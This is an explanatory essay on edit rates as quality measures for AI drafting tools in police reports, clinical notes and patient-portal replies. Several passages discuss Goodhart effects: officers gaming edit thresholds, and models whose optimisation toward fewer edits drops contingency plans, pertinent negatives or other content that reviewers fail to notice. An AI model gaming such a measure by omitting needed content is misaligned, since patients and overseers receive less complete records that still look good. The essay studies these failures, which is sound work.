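A department that worries that officers submit drafts without reading them can turn on a setting that requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. An officer who changes fewer either can't submit the report or, in a milder version, sees a warning and can submit it anyway.

Axon's user guide explains what counts:

- Moving words without changing them counts.
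- Deleting words counts.
- Writing new text in place of a placeholder counts, but deleting the placeholder does not.
- Removing an error that the software planted on purpose does not count.

With a 10% threshold, the officer has to change 40 words of a 400-word draft. The table assumes each moved, deleted or replaced word counts once.

| What the officer does | Words changed | Share of draft | Meets 10%? |
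|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a 25-word sentence up a paragraph and deletes a 15-word one | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| Watches the whole recording and corrects a street name and a license plate | 2 | 0.5% | No |

The first officer hasn't checked any facts, while the second has done what the department wants but must still change 38 more words. A higher threshold doesn't help much, because moving two 80-word paragraphs would satisfy even the 40% requirement.

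Some officers will meet an edit requirement just by filling in the blanks. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* opens with a sample traffic-stop report that has seven placeholders in about 250 words. Filling each with four words would add up to more than 10% of the report. Those additions could be valuable, since they supply what the audio left out, but an officer can write all of them without checking the sentences in between.

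This is a causal Goodhart effect. When editing is voluntary, an officer who edits a report heavily has probably read it carefully. Once the software requires edits, officers can make them without reading carefully. The translator who swapped synonyms to earn money had the same kind of incentive.

Requiring edits does make it harder to sign a report without opening it, and an officer looking for a sentence to cut may notice an error. An experiment could test whether officers catch more errors with the requirement, but nobody appears to have run one.

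The requirement also conflicts with Customized Rules, because the better the drafts fit the department, the more unnecessary changes officers must make to meet the threshold. In the example above, the officer originally changed 40 words for good reasons, exactly meeting the 10% threshold. After Draft One learned the department's style, only ten useful changes remained, so the officer would have to invent 30 more.

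### Sentences about squirrels

Departments can also have Draft One plant "obvious errors" in the text. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. In another, rock-paper-scissors determines a suspect's fate. The planted sentences appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, not in the preview, and the officer can't submit or copy the text until they are gone.

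Removing the sentence about squirrels shows that the officer looked at that part of the page, so this check stops officers who sign without looking. But the sentence is obviously false, so someone who had never met the driver or heard the recording could delete it while skimming, without learning whether the car was silver or the driver admitted to speeding.

The planted errors are also a poor measure of how often officers catch real mistakes. The software blocks submission until the officer has removed every planted error, so the success rate for submitted reports is always 100%. The number of failed attempts to submit would be more informative. Realistic planted errors, such as a wrong street name, could also be a better measure.

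Real errors are sometimes as absurd. In Heber City, Utah, an AI wrote in a police report that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A police sergeant told FOX 13 News that this was when the department learned the importance of correcting AI-written reports. A similar error would be much harder to notice if the television had been showing a crime drama and a plausible threat from it had ended up in the draft.

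Departments don't have to use any of these checks. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses journalist Tekendra Parmar's investigation for Mother Jones, which found departments disabling oversight tools. Software bugs can also defeat the checks. Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

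### How required edits could shape later drafts

Taken together, these features could form a loop. This is an inference from Axon's descriptions of them, and nobody has reported that it happens.

Suppose a department sets a 10% edit threshold. Many drafts end with a sentence like the one in Axon's sample report, in which the driver thanks the officer and both leave without further incident. Officers learn that deleting this sentence is the quickest way to meet the threshold, and they do so in 65% of reports. Customized Rules then finds the deletion in more than 60% of pairs and may treat it as the department's preferred format. If it does, later drafts omit the sentence, officers have to cut something else, and the process can repeat.

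Each round would remove whatever officers find easiest to delete, whether or not a reader needs it. For example, a sentence saying the driver left calmly might matter a great deal if the driver later complained of an injury.

Edit Analysis may also count changes that officers make only to meet a threshold. If so, drafts will look less accurate in a department that requires 40% editing than in one that requires none, even if the drafts are equally good. Axon's public descriptions don't mention separating required edits from voluntary ones.

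Several things could stop the loop. Officers might pad their reports in such varied ways that no habit reaches 60%. Axon's reviewers might reject a rule that removes content, and a department can switch off the customized drafts. The 60% filter is probably the strongest protection, because only very common habits pass it. It would fail only where officers used the same shortcut, which is most likely in a department where the requirement had become a formality.

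### Drafts that disappeared

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the software did not keep the original draft, so once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, no record showed which words came from the AI.

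The remaining logs recorded only that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgment or changed a setting. Lafayette's police could not list the reports that had begun as AI drafts. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One".

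Axon chose this design. Its product manager for generative AI said in a recorded discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and attorneys' offices. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company argued that Draft One follows existing practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report.

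The comparison with ordinary drafts is somewhat persuasive, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report typed by hand. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, combines the work of an officer and a company's software. EFF has the better argument when it comes to measuring errors, because without the draft, an investigator who finds a false statement in a signed report can't tell whether the AI wrote it and the officer missed it, or the officer added it.

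According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, California now requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the final report, and only the signed report counts as the officer's statement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 524, on October 10, 2025, as Police1 reported, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *SB 524*, a law firm's guide to the act, explains that the law covers narratives that AI drafts automatically from body or vehicle camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. A report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to verify that the facts are correct.

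The act also limits what vendors may do with the data. According to a machine-generated summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, the act allows some use for refining the system, which might permit projects like Edit Analysis.

Axon responded to the new requirements with an option to retain original drafts, scheduled for December 2025. The option is off by default, which Axon says is to avoid storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. When a department turns it on, the software saves the version the officer saw in the preview, without any planted errors, but no intermediate versions.

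This should make an independent edit rate possible for the first time in many departments. It could also support a better check, in which an auditor uses the draft, the final report and the recording to find errors that the officer left in place, without relying on edits. Outside California, however, a department may never have turned the option on.

### How much do officers change?

No published study appears to report how much officers edit Draft One's drafts. Kulkarni and colleagues found that users rated the drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average and thought they had saved about 22 minutes per report. Their study doesn't include an edit rate, the share of drafts left unedited or a count of corrected errors.

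Even Axon's records may be incomplete. A spokesman for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers typically paste the draft into a Word document and edit it there. If Axon's records stop when the officer copies the text, they would show those drafts as unedited, however thoroughly the officer revised them later.

The time officers spend on reports suggests that many do more than sign the drafts. On *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, which is funded by the US Justice Department, the criminologist Ian Adams described a randomized trial in which Draft One saved officers no time. In Anchorage, Alaska, EFF reports, reviewing the drafts reduced the time officers saved by not writing them. Neither finding shows what officers changed, and asking them may not settle that question, since about half of the officers in Adams's trial believed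 the tool had saved them time.

People in a lower-stakes setting edited very little. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants looked for faults in AI systems, and a second AI drafted their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 drafts (94%) without edits. One participant admitted to not spending much time thinking about the reports. Police officers may behave differently, because a defense attorney can question them about every line.

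The best evidence about the finished reports comes from Adams et al., who asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomized trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), 20 of the reports had begun as Draft One drafts. The supervisors rated these lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile, but their ratings of overall quality did not reliably differ.

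Axon's own blind comparison of 59 reports of each kind found Draft One reports better in terminology and coherence and about equal in completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The two studies don't directly contradict each other on accuracy, because Axon didn't ask its raters about accuracy. The accuracy result from Adams et al. is only suggestive, because it is one of several ratings, barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.038), and measures how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors.

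If the difference is real, officers' edits did not bring the AI-assisted reports up to the standard of the others. Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower but did not send more of them back, approving about 22% of reports in each group.

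## AI scribes: the share of words retained as a quality measure

Edit rates for Draft One remain unpublished, but several health systems have released figures for AI scribes. In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, a vendor measured the share of each note's words that physicians kept, and the physicians rated some of the drafts for errors. The pilot provides both edit rates and error rates for the same tool, but not for individual notes.

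### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe transcribes a recording of the visit using speech recognition, then uses a language model to select what belongs in the note and write it up. The clinician reviews the draft, edits it and signs it.

*For the record* describes errors in both transcription and note writing. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, one speech recognizer turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. Recognizers also often miss "mm-hm", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. Reported rates suggest that about 1.5% of sentences in notes are invented and that notes omit about 3.5% of sentences in transcripts. If nobody had corrected them, 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

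*A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a scribe that Included Health, a telehealth company, built for its own use. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the visit. GPT-4o then writes three parts of the note at the same time: the history of the present illness, a summary of vital signs and earlier visits, and the assessment and plan. A second prompt checks each part before the software joins them. The clinician usually has a draft within about 15 seconds and writes up any physical examination without AI.

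### How length changes the score

The vendor in the UC Davis pilot calculated

share retained = 1 − (words added + words replaced + words deleted) / words in the final note

The researchers converted this to the percentage of words changed, which is an edit rate.

Because the formula divides by the length of the final note, the same corrections produce a lower edit rate in a longer note. A vendor could therefore halve the edit rate by doubling the length of its drafts, if physicians leave the extra text alone. In the table below, a physician replaces ten words in a 200-word draft and in the same draft with 200 words of padding, and the edit rate falls from 5% to 2.5%.

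| Draft | What happens to the padding | Edits | Words in final note | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | There is none | 10 | 200 | 5.0% |
| 400 words | The physician leaves it in | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
| 400 words | The physician deletes 10 words of it | 20 | 390 | 5.1% |
| 400 words | The physician deletes all of it | 210 | 200 | 105% |

If physicians delete just ten of the 200 extra words, the vendor gains nothing. The formula therefore rewards padding only when physicians leave nearly all of it in, and otherwise discourages it. It's unclear whether physicians more often keep padding or remove it. *For the record* reports that several studies found that notes grew longer after clinics adopted scribes, but that clinicians at some hospitals cut drafts heavily.

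The last row also shows that the share retained can fall below zero. The highest edit rate in the pilot was exactly 100%, so the vendor may cap the measure.

The formula counts every word equally, whatever it means, and this is a bigger problem than length. Correcting "once" to "twice" in a dosing instruction changes 0.25% of a 400-word note, so the share retained would still round to 100%. Physicians in the pilot rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 5. A wrong dose in the treatment plan was one example of a 4, while an irrelevant detail about the patient's ability to use a computer was a 1. Deleting a 12-word sentence about the computer would lower the share retained 12 times as much as correcting the dose.

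Counting characters instead of words doesn't solve this. Morse and colleagues define the edit rate as the Levenshtein distance in characters divided by the length of the draft. By that count, correcting "left" to "right" takes four edits, while abbreviating "right" to "R" takes five.

### The UC Davis pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered for the pilot used the scribe for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply edit data for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Average edit rates for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physicians worked in different specialties and saw different patients, but a spread that wide suggests that the edit rate depends heavily on who is reviewing.

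The physicians also rated 356 drafts. They found omissions in 18% of them and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had misreported details from the visit or attributed them to the wrong person. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they rated at least one error a 4 or 5, meaning it could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* does not link the two sets of data note by note, so it cannot show how many errors physicians left in. If serious errors were equally common in the 960 notes with edit data, about 51 of those notes would have contained one. The published figures would be the same whether physicians corrected all 51 or none, because they could have made their edits elsewhere in the notes. Neither extreme is likely, but the edit rate doesn't indicate where between them the true number lies.

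The results by specialty suggest that more heavily edited drafts don't necessarily contain more errors. Otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score for safety, yet the median edit rate in their specialty was 34.4%. In family practice, some drafts scored below 2 out of 4, but the median edit rate was only 8.3%. This may be due to chance, since there was edit data for only 21 otolaryngology notes. The otolaryngologists may also have been rewriting accurate drafts to suit their specialty.

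Linking the data would still miss some errors, because the physicians were rating drafts of their own notes, and a physician who doesn't notice an error will neither correct nor report it. Linked records could show whether physicians fixed the errors they noticed, but to find the others, someone has to compare the signed note with a recording or transcript. As a related improvement, the researchers suggest having several reviewers check drafts against transcripts.

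The researchers also make a reasonable case for monitoring both measures. A rating took a median of only 38 seconds, but most physicians completed fewer than the 20 requested, whereas edit data are collected automatically. They propose tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in physicians' vigilance. On this view, a rise in the unedited share should be investigated because it isn't necessarily a success.

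Physicians' ratings can help explain such a rise, since they should show whether the drafts have improved. But physicians who have stopped reading closely may also report fewer errors, so both measures would improve together. UC Davis was still investigating how well the vendor's figures correlate with the ratings. The paper does not name the vendor or say whether it uses the measure to choose or train its models.

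### What clinicians change

What a model would learn from edits depends on what clinicians change. The table gives examples of five kinds of edit. All but the omission come from Guo and colleagues' study of notes at the University of California, Irvine.

| Kind of edit | Example | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Lexapro" becomes "escitalopram" | To use generic drug names |
| Certainty | "due to" becomes "likely due to" | To hedge claims about causes |
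| Structure | A long paragraph becomes a numbered plan | To use the clinician's layout |
| Omission | The clinician adds a symptom that the patient mentioned | To include similar details from the transcript |
| Fact | A hospitalization becomes an emergency department visit | To follow the transcript, if it has the right answer |

A model can learn the first three from the edited text alone. To learn correctly from omissions and factual errors, it also needs the source it would have needed to write the correct note.

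Learning to hedge could make a scribe's notes better or worse. One clinician in the study changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug reaction after a negative test, and a scribe's notes should reflect that kind of doubt. Guo and colleagues recommend that scribes use appropriately cautious language by default. But training a model to avoid edits could also teach it to hedge when the evidence is clear. Changes in certainty appeared in only 4.1% of the edited passages, so they would probably have little influence on training.

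#### Cutting at one hospital, adding at another

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians mostly cut and reorganize AI drafts. The study compared 71,173 note sections that Abridge's scribe drafted at UC Irvine with the clinicians' final versions. It used a dictionary that matches everyday health terms to clinical ones to find where clinicians had replaced an everyday term with a clinical one. Everyday terms fell by 28% and clinical terms by 29% between draft and final note. Direct swaps, such as changing "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", accounted for only about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians removed.

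Editing habits varied between clinicians here too. Of the 207 clinicians with more than ten note sections each, 28 heavily restructured drafts and four accepted every section essentially unchanged. Specialty did not significantly explain the differences.

Doctors at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne mostly added to their AI scribe's drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts, drafts and final notes for 248 emergency visits. The scribe wrote about 44,600 words. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted only 2,274, which is an edit rate of more than a third by the UC Davis vendor's formula.

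Of the 872 passages that doctors added, 722 (83%) contained information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out. These are good training examples, because a model can learn to include details that its source supports. But they cover only the omissions that doctors noticed. The researchers could have used the transcripts to look for the rest, but they report only what the doctors added or deleted.

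A model trained on the Irvine notes might therefore learn to write less, and one trained on the Melbourne notes to write more. The formula also counts cutting words as a larger change than adding the same number. Adding 100 words to a 300-word draft changes 25% of the final note, while cutting 100 words from a 400-word draft changes 33%. A vendor trying to lower its edit rate would do better with drafts slightly too short than slightly too long, even though a missing detail is harder to notice than an unnecessary one.

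#### Sections that clinicians stop using

Clinicians can also avoid editing by not using the draft. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some clinicians either edit extensively or use the scribe only for the sections they consider reliable. Those who face closer scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported putting more effort into corrections.

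The edit rate can fall without any improvement in the scribe if physicians stop using the sections they edit most and the vendor counts only the sections they use. For example, a physician might make 10 edits in a 200-word history and 60 in a 200-word assessment, for an overall rate of 17.5%. If she starts typing her own assessments, the vendor counts only the history and her edit rate falls to 5%, although the scribe has become less useful to her.

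### Training on the signed note

Morse and colleagues tried to teach a model the edits clinicians commonly make. They collected about 130,000 drafts from Included Health's scribe, along with the versions clinicians submitted. They trained BART, a small language model, to turn a drafted history of the present illness into the submitted one. The company did not keep visit transcripts, so the model had only the draft to work from.

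The table compares the results. The similarity score, called BERTScore, estimates how closely two texts match in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Version of the history | Average length in characters | Similarity to the submitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted by the clinician | 1,169 | – |
| Original draft | 1,215 | 0.97 |
| Draft rewritten by the trained model | 1,005 | 0.92 |

The model's rewritten histories were less repetitive, which clinicians might welcome. But the model shortened the drafts by an average of 210 characters, while clinicians had shortened them by only 46. Its versions were also less similar to the submitted histories than the unedited drafts were, even though it was trained to reproduce the submitted histories.

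The missing transcripts probably explain much of this. Clinicians both delete text and add information. A model given only the draft can learn what to delete, but it has no source for the added information, so it would reproduce the cuts without the additions that partly offset them.

Some of the cuts removed pertinent negatives, which are symptoms whose absence helps rule out a diagnosis. A later physician may need to know that someone asked about chest pain, but if the reviewing clinician doesn't notice that "no chest pain" is missing, the edit rate stays low. The researchers presented the model as a proof of concept and left it to future work to find out whether clinicians prefer the shorter notes.

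#### From every edit to selected edits

In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) matched drafts to clinicians' edited summaries of patient visits piece by piece and used the matches to improve a summarizer. Jeong and colleagues point out that this approach assumes every edit is a suitable training example. In their experiment, training on unfiltered edits made summaries less faithful to the records.

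That result and the one at Included Health look like two responses to the same problem, which is that clinicians add information the model doesn't have. The model at Included Health left such information out, while the models that Jeong and colleagues trained learned to add unsupported details.

Jeong and colleagues also tried to separate edits of personal taste from edits that most clinicians would make. Their software's labels matched those of nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits, and the nurse practitioners themselves were unanimous on only 16. Removing the edits labeled as personal made two of the three models more faithful to the records but reduced the improvement in matching what clinicians had written, so some of those edits apparently contained useful clinical lessons.

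The lead researchers did this work as interns at Abridge, but the paper does not report training a commercial product on edits. Companies such as Included Health and Abridge are studying edits as training data, but neither company's project directly rewarded a model for needing less editing. Researchers have tried that approach with patient messages.

### When signed notes return

Errors in a signed note can affect later notes even if nobody trains a model on them. In their commentary *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) describe how other clinicians and software copy, summarize and code signed notes. If a note gives the wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it. If it omits shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. Sorin and Klang argue that researchers should follow errors through the record after signing.

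Scribes can add to this problem when they draw on the patient's record. Included Health's scribe summarizes findings from visits in the previous six months, so it may repeat an error that a clinician missed in an earlier note. The repeated error may be harder to catch, because the draft will match the record if a physician checks it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how errors could build up. Suppose 5% of signed notes contain a new error that the physician left in, each draft repeats any error in the previous note, and physicians catch a repeated error 30% of the time. The share of notes with an error would then rise from 5% of first notes to about 8% of second notes and 11% of third notes, and level off near 15%. An audit that counted only new errors would find them in 5% of notes each time.

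Repeated errors could also undermine the filter that Jeong and colleagues designed, which undoes clinical edits that the patient's earlier notes don't support. If several earlier notes wrongly place a tremor in the left hand, and a physician who examines the patient corrects the latest draft to "right hand", the filter would undo the correction and put the mistake back into the training text. This follows from how the filter defines support, but the paper does not report a case of it.

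#### Signed notes as the standard of truth

Signed notes can also be reused as training examples or as the standard for judging new drafts. Morse and colleagues treated submitted notes as the ground truth because Included Health requires clinicians to review every draft thoroughly. That is reasonable for studying what clinicians change, but circular as a test of accuracy. When a clinician misses an error, it appears in both the draft and the submitted note, which raises the similarity score.

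Part of the 0.97 similarity between drafts and submitted notes therefore exists because clinicians started from the drafts. A different scribe could write an equally accurate note and score lower because it included different details or wording. *For the record* cites research in which only 35.8% of statements were consistent across scribes documenting the same visit. A hospital that used its signed notes to compare scribes would favor the one it already had.

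Training a model on signed notes is circular in the same way. At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, so most of the text in a typical signed note came from the scribe. A model trained on such notes would largely learn to imitate an earlier model, including errors that physicians didn't notice.

Using notes from before a hospital adopted its scribe would avoid recycling AI text, but it would not solve every problem. Jeong and colleagues saw similar trends whether they trained models on unfiltered edits or on summaries that clinicians had written themselves, with knowledge the models lacked.

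Recordings and transcripts could help identify which unedited sentences are correct, but hospitals and vendors often have good reasons to delete them. *For the record* notes that guidance from England's National Health Service recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but someone who later questions a sentence in a signed note may have only the clinician's memory to check it against.

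## Patient messages: training drafts to need less editing

Many hospitals let patients message their clinicians through a secure website called a patient portal. Answering these messages takes a lot of time, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system. They trained models on these exchanges and scored the models' drafts by how much editing a clinician would need to do. They used the score to compare methods but never as a reward during training, so the optimization pressure on it was mild. The results still show what kinds of drafts the score favors.

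### Predicting edits from a clinician's own reply

The scoring tool, EditJudge, compares an AI draft with a reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. It splits the clinician's reply into sentences, and a small language model looks for matching content in the draft for each one. A sentence with no match is an expected addition, because the clinician would have to write it. Any sentence left over in the draft is an expected deletion. Then

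precision = matches / (matches + deletions)

recall = matches / (matches + additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contains. Edit-F1 is high only if both are high.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news release about the study, describes a 32-year-old woman who had constant nausea and was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Suppose the physician's full reply has four sentences that express sympathy, ask about pregnancy, offer an appointment and tell her to go to the emergency department if she can't keep fluids down. The table scores three possible drafts against that reply.

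| Draft | Matches | Deletions | Additions | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy, an appointment and four sentences on diet | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sympathy and an appointment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Sympathy only | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Cutting the advice on diet improves the score, as it should. But a draft that only says "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell" scores as well as the first draft, because the score counts every sentence equally, whether it expresses sympathy or is an instruction to go to the emergency department.

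Seegmiller and colleagues interpret edit-F1 as the share of editing that a draft saves compared with deleting it all and writing a new reply. For the first draft, starting over this way would take six deletions and four additions. Keeping the two matching sentences reduces these ten changes to six, a saving of 40%. But a clinician starting from an empty page would need only four additions.

If a deletion takes as much work as an addition, a draft saves work compared with an empty page only when its precision is above 0.5. No method in the study averaged more than 0.22. Deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one, so the drafts could still save time, but the researchers did not measure time.

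EditJudge matches meaning instead of exact words, so it is less sensitive to taste than the edit rates vendors use for visit notes. On 50 test sentences, it agreed with the researchers 96% of the time about whether the draft contained a match. But all of its training and test examples used drafts from one untrained model, so its accuracy on the trained models' drafts is less certain.

### Five ways to produce a draft

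The researchers interviewed clinicians and read real replies to identify eight themes that a good reply may contain. The themes include empathy, questions about symptoms, medical assessment and contingency planning (telling patients what to do if they get worse).

They then tested five methods on three small open models. The simplest was to give the model the message and a summary of the patient's chart and ask for a reply. The second added a description of the eight themes to the instructions, and the third added five similar past messages with their real replies. The fourth was supervised fine-tuning on the clinicians' replies in about 144,000 of the exchanges.

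The fifth method, TADPOLE, trains the fine-tuned model further on preference pairs, using direct preference optimization. The fine-tuned model writes 8,000 replies, and a larger model makes two altered copies of each, an "enhanced" one with more content on a chosen theme and a "corrupted" one with less. For contingency planning, the enhanced copy might add "If you're feeling dizzy, please call triage", and the corrupted copy might drop a similar line. The researchers tried several ways of pairing the texts and chose to mark the enhanced copy as better than the corrupted one.

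Most preference pairs discussed so far came from edits to drafts. TADPOLE's pairs instead reflect the researchers' view of what a reply should contain, so they can teach a model to include content that reviewers often fail to add.

### Fewer deletions, more omissions

The precision, recall and edit-F1 figures below come from 300 real messages that four experienced nurses answered for the study. The last two columns are averages over the study's three test sets, with software identifying the themes.

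| Method | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 | Drafts with a contingency plan | Drafts that ask about symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 18% | 2% |
| Themes in the instructions | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 18% | 26% |
| Past replies as examples | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 11% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 2% | 2% |
| TADPOLE | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 25% | 29% |
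| Clinicians' own replies | – | – | – | 22% | 36% |

Fine-tuning doubled precision, but recall fell from 0.26 to 0.16. The fine-tuned drafts contained less text that the nurses would have deleted, but they also left out more of what the nurses wanted to say. Recall also fell on the other two test sets, from 0.31 to 0.17 and from 0.29 to 0.18.

Seegmiller and colleagues do not report the length of the AI drafts, but it can be roughly estimated by dividing recall by precision. By this estimate, the drafts were about 3.7 times as long as the nurses' replies before fine-tuning and about the same length afterward. The table shows the estimated number of edits needed for every 100 sentences the nurses wrote, based on the average scores. It also includes two hypothetical drafts for comparison, a long draft cut at random to the length of the fine-tuned one and an empty page.

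| Draft | Sentences | Matches | Deletions | Additions | Total edits | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 371 | 26 | 345 | 74 | 419 | 0.11 |
| The same, cut at random | 107 | 7 | 99 | 93 | 192 | 0.07 |
| After fine-tuning | 107 | 16 | 91 | 84 | 175 | 0.15 |
| Empty page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Fine-tuning cuts total edits by more than half, entirely through fewer deletions. Most of that drop comes from the drafts being shorter, since cutting text at random reduces edits nearly as much. But the fine-tuned drafts contain about twice as many matches as the randomly cut ones, so the model did learn something about what nurses say. Edit-F1 reflects this difference and is lower for the randomly cut draft than for the original. In this respect it is a better measure than a plain count of edits, which ranks an empty draft as the best.

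In live use, the effect of an omission depends on whether the reviewer notices it. *For the record* cites simulation studies that suggest omissions are easy to miss. Suppose clinicians delete every sentence they don't want but notice and add only a quarter of what is missing. Fine-tuning would then cut their edits by 69%, from about 364 to 112, a larger drop than before. But the replies they send would be slightly less complete, with the number of missing sentences rising from about 56 to 63.

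#### A missing contingency plan

Much of what EditJudge counts as missing from a draft reflects differences between clinicians, so not every missing sentence matters. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, recall was only 0.25 and edit-F1 was 0.24.

The loss of contingency plans is more worrying, because these sentences tell a patient when to seek urgent care. They appeared in 18% of drafts before fine-tuning and 2% afterward. The likely cause is that fine-tuning trained the model to imitate replies clinicians had sent under the time pressure of ordinary work. Only 3% of such replies in a test set contained a contingency plan. When the researchers asked the nurses what they would write with unlimited time, they included one in 7% of replies. A physician who answered 100 partly synthetic messages on the same terms included one in 56%.

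TADPOLE restored the plans to 25% of drafts, but its edit-F1 was the same as the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher, 0.60 to 0.59, on a second version of the score that measures only whether the draft and reply cover the same themes. When the researchers scored drafts against replies from ordinary work, the fine-tuned model did better on both versions. A hospital that chose between the models by scoring drafts against its own past replies would pick the one that almost never tells patients what to do if they get worse.

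Leaving out a contingency plan might not be a bad choice for every patient. Some clinicians told the researchers that the benefits of these plans don't outweigh the burden on patients. When three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, no message got a plan from all three, and 47% didn't get one from any of them.

Such disagreement could also affect the filter for personal edits that Jeong and colleagues tested on hospital summaries. Their instructions classify an edit as personal if it may reflect a clinician's own threshold for including information. Applied to patient messages, the same rule might discard edits in which a careful clinician added a contingency plan. The study didn't test safety, so it can't show whether any of the missing plans would have mattered to a patient.

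#### From edit-F1 to "accuracy"

Dartmouth reports that tailoring AI to individual physicians raised accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. In the paper, the 33% is an improvement in drafting performance, which the researchers measured by similarity to clinicians' replies. The 26% is the edit-F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the themes in its instructions, a score that compares editing the draft with deleting it and starting again. Neither method adapted a model to an individual physician.

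Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses in the release that drafts will bring substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. He may be right about saving time, but a draft could also fall below 30% by leaving things out.

### Replies written without seeing the draft

If a draft leaves out a question and the clinician doesn't notice, the live edit rate doesn't count the omission. EditJudge avoids this problem when the clinician writes the reply without seeing a draft. If the clinician's reply asks about pregnancy and the draft doesn't, the draft loses points.

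This holds for two of the three test sets. The nurses and the physician wrote their replies on a form that showed only the patient's message and a summary of the chart.

It is less certain that the third set, 300 replies that clinicians sent through the portal between January 2020 and September 2024, was written without AI drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues describe their hospital network as "not an early adopter" of language models in the clinic, which suggests that few or none of the replies began as AI drafts. But they never say so outright, and Dartmouth describes the portal as one that uses AI to draft physicians' responses. Replies from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are very unlikely to have begun as AI drafts. If some later ones did, the drafts may have influenced the replies used as the standard, and the same would apply to the training data.

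*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* uses 146,681 Stanford records from late 2024 and early 2025, each linking a patient's message to an AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. The researchers built an automated checker that uses up to five similar past replies to look for errors in a new draft. With these replies, the checker agreed with a physician on 50 of 100 messages, compared with 33 without them. However, the past replies come from the same records, so clinicians wrote them when AI drafts were available. If the drafts regularly omitted a warning and clinicians didn't add it, the checker could treat the omission as normal practice.

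Independent replies also have a weakness. EditJudge assumes that a clinician will turn every draft into the reply they would have written from scratch, but reviewers often accept a different reply, either because it is just as good or because they don't notice what is wrong with it.

### Unreliable and irresponsible drafts

Seegmiller and colleagues distinguish unreliable drafts, which need so much editing that they add to the clinician's work, from irresponsible drafts, which are poor but go to the patient unedited. Unreliable drafts count as failures under a live edit rate and irresponsible ones count as successes, although the irresponsible ones are more dangerous.

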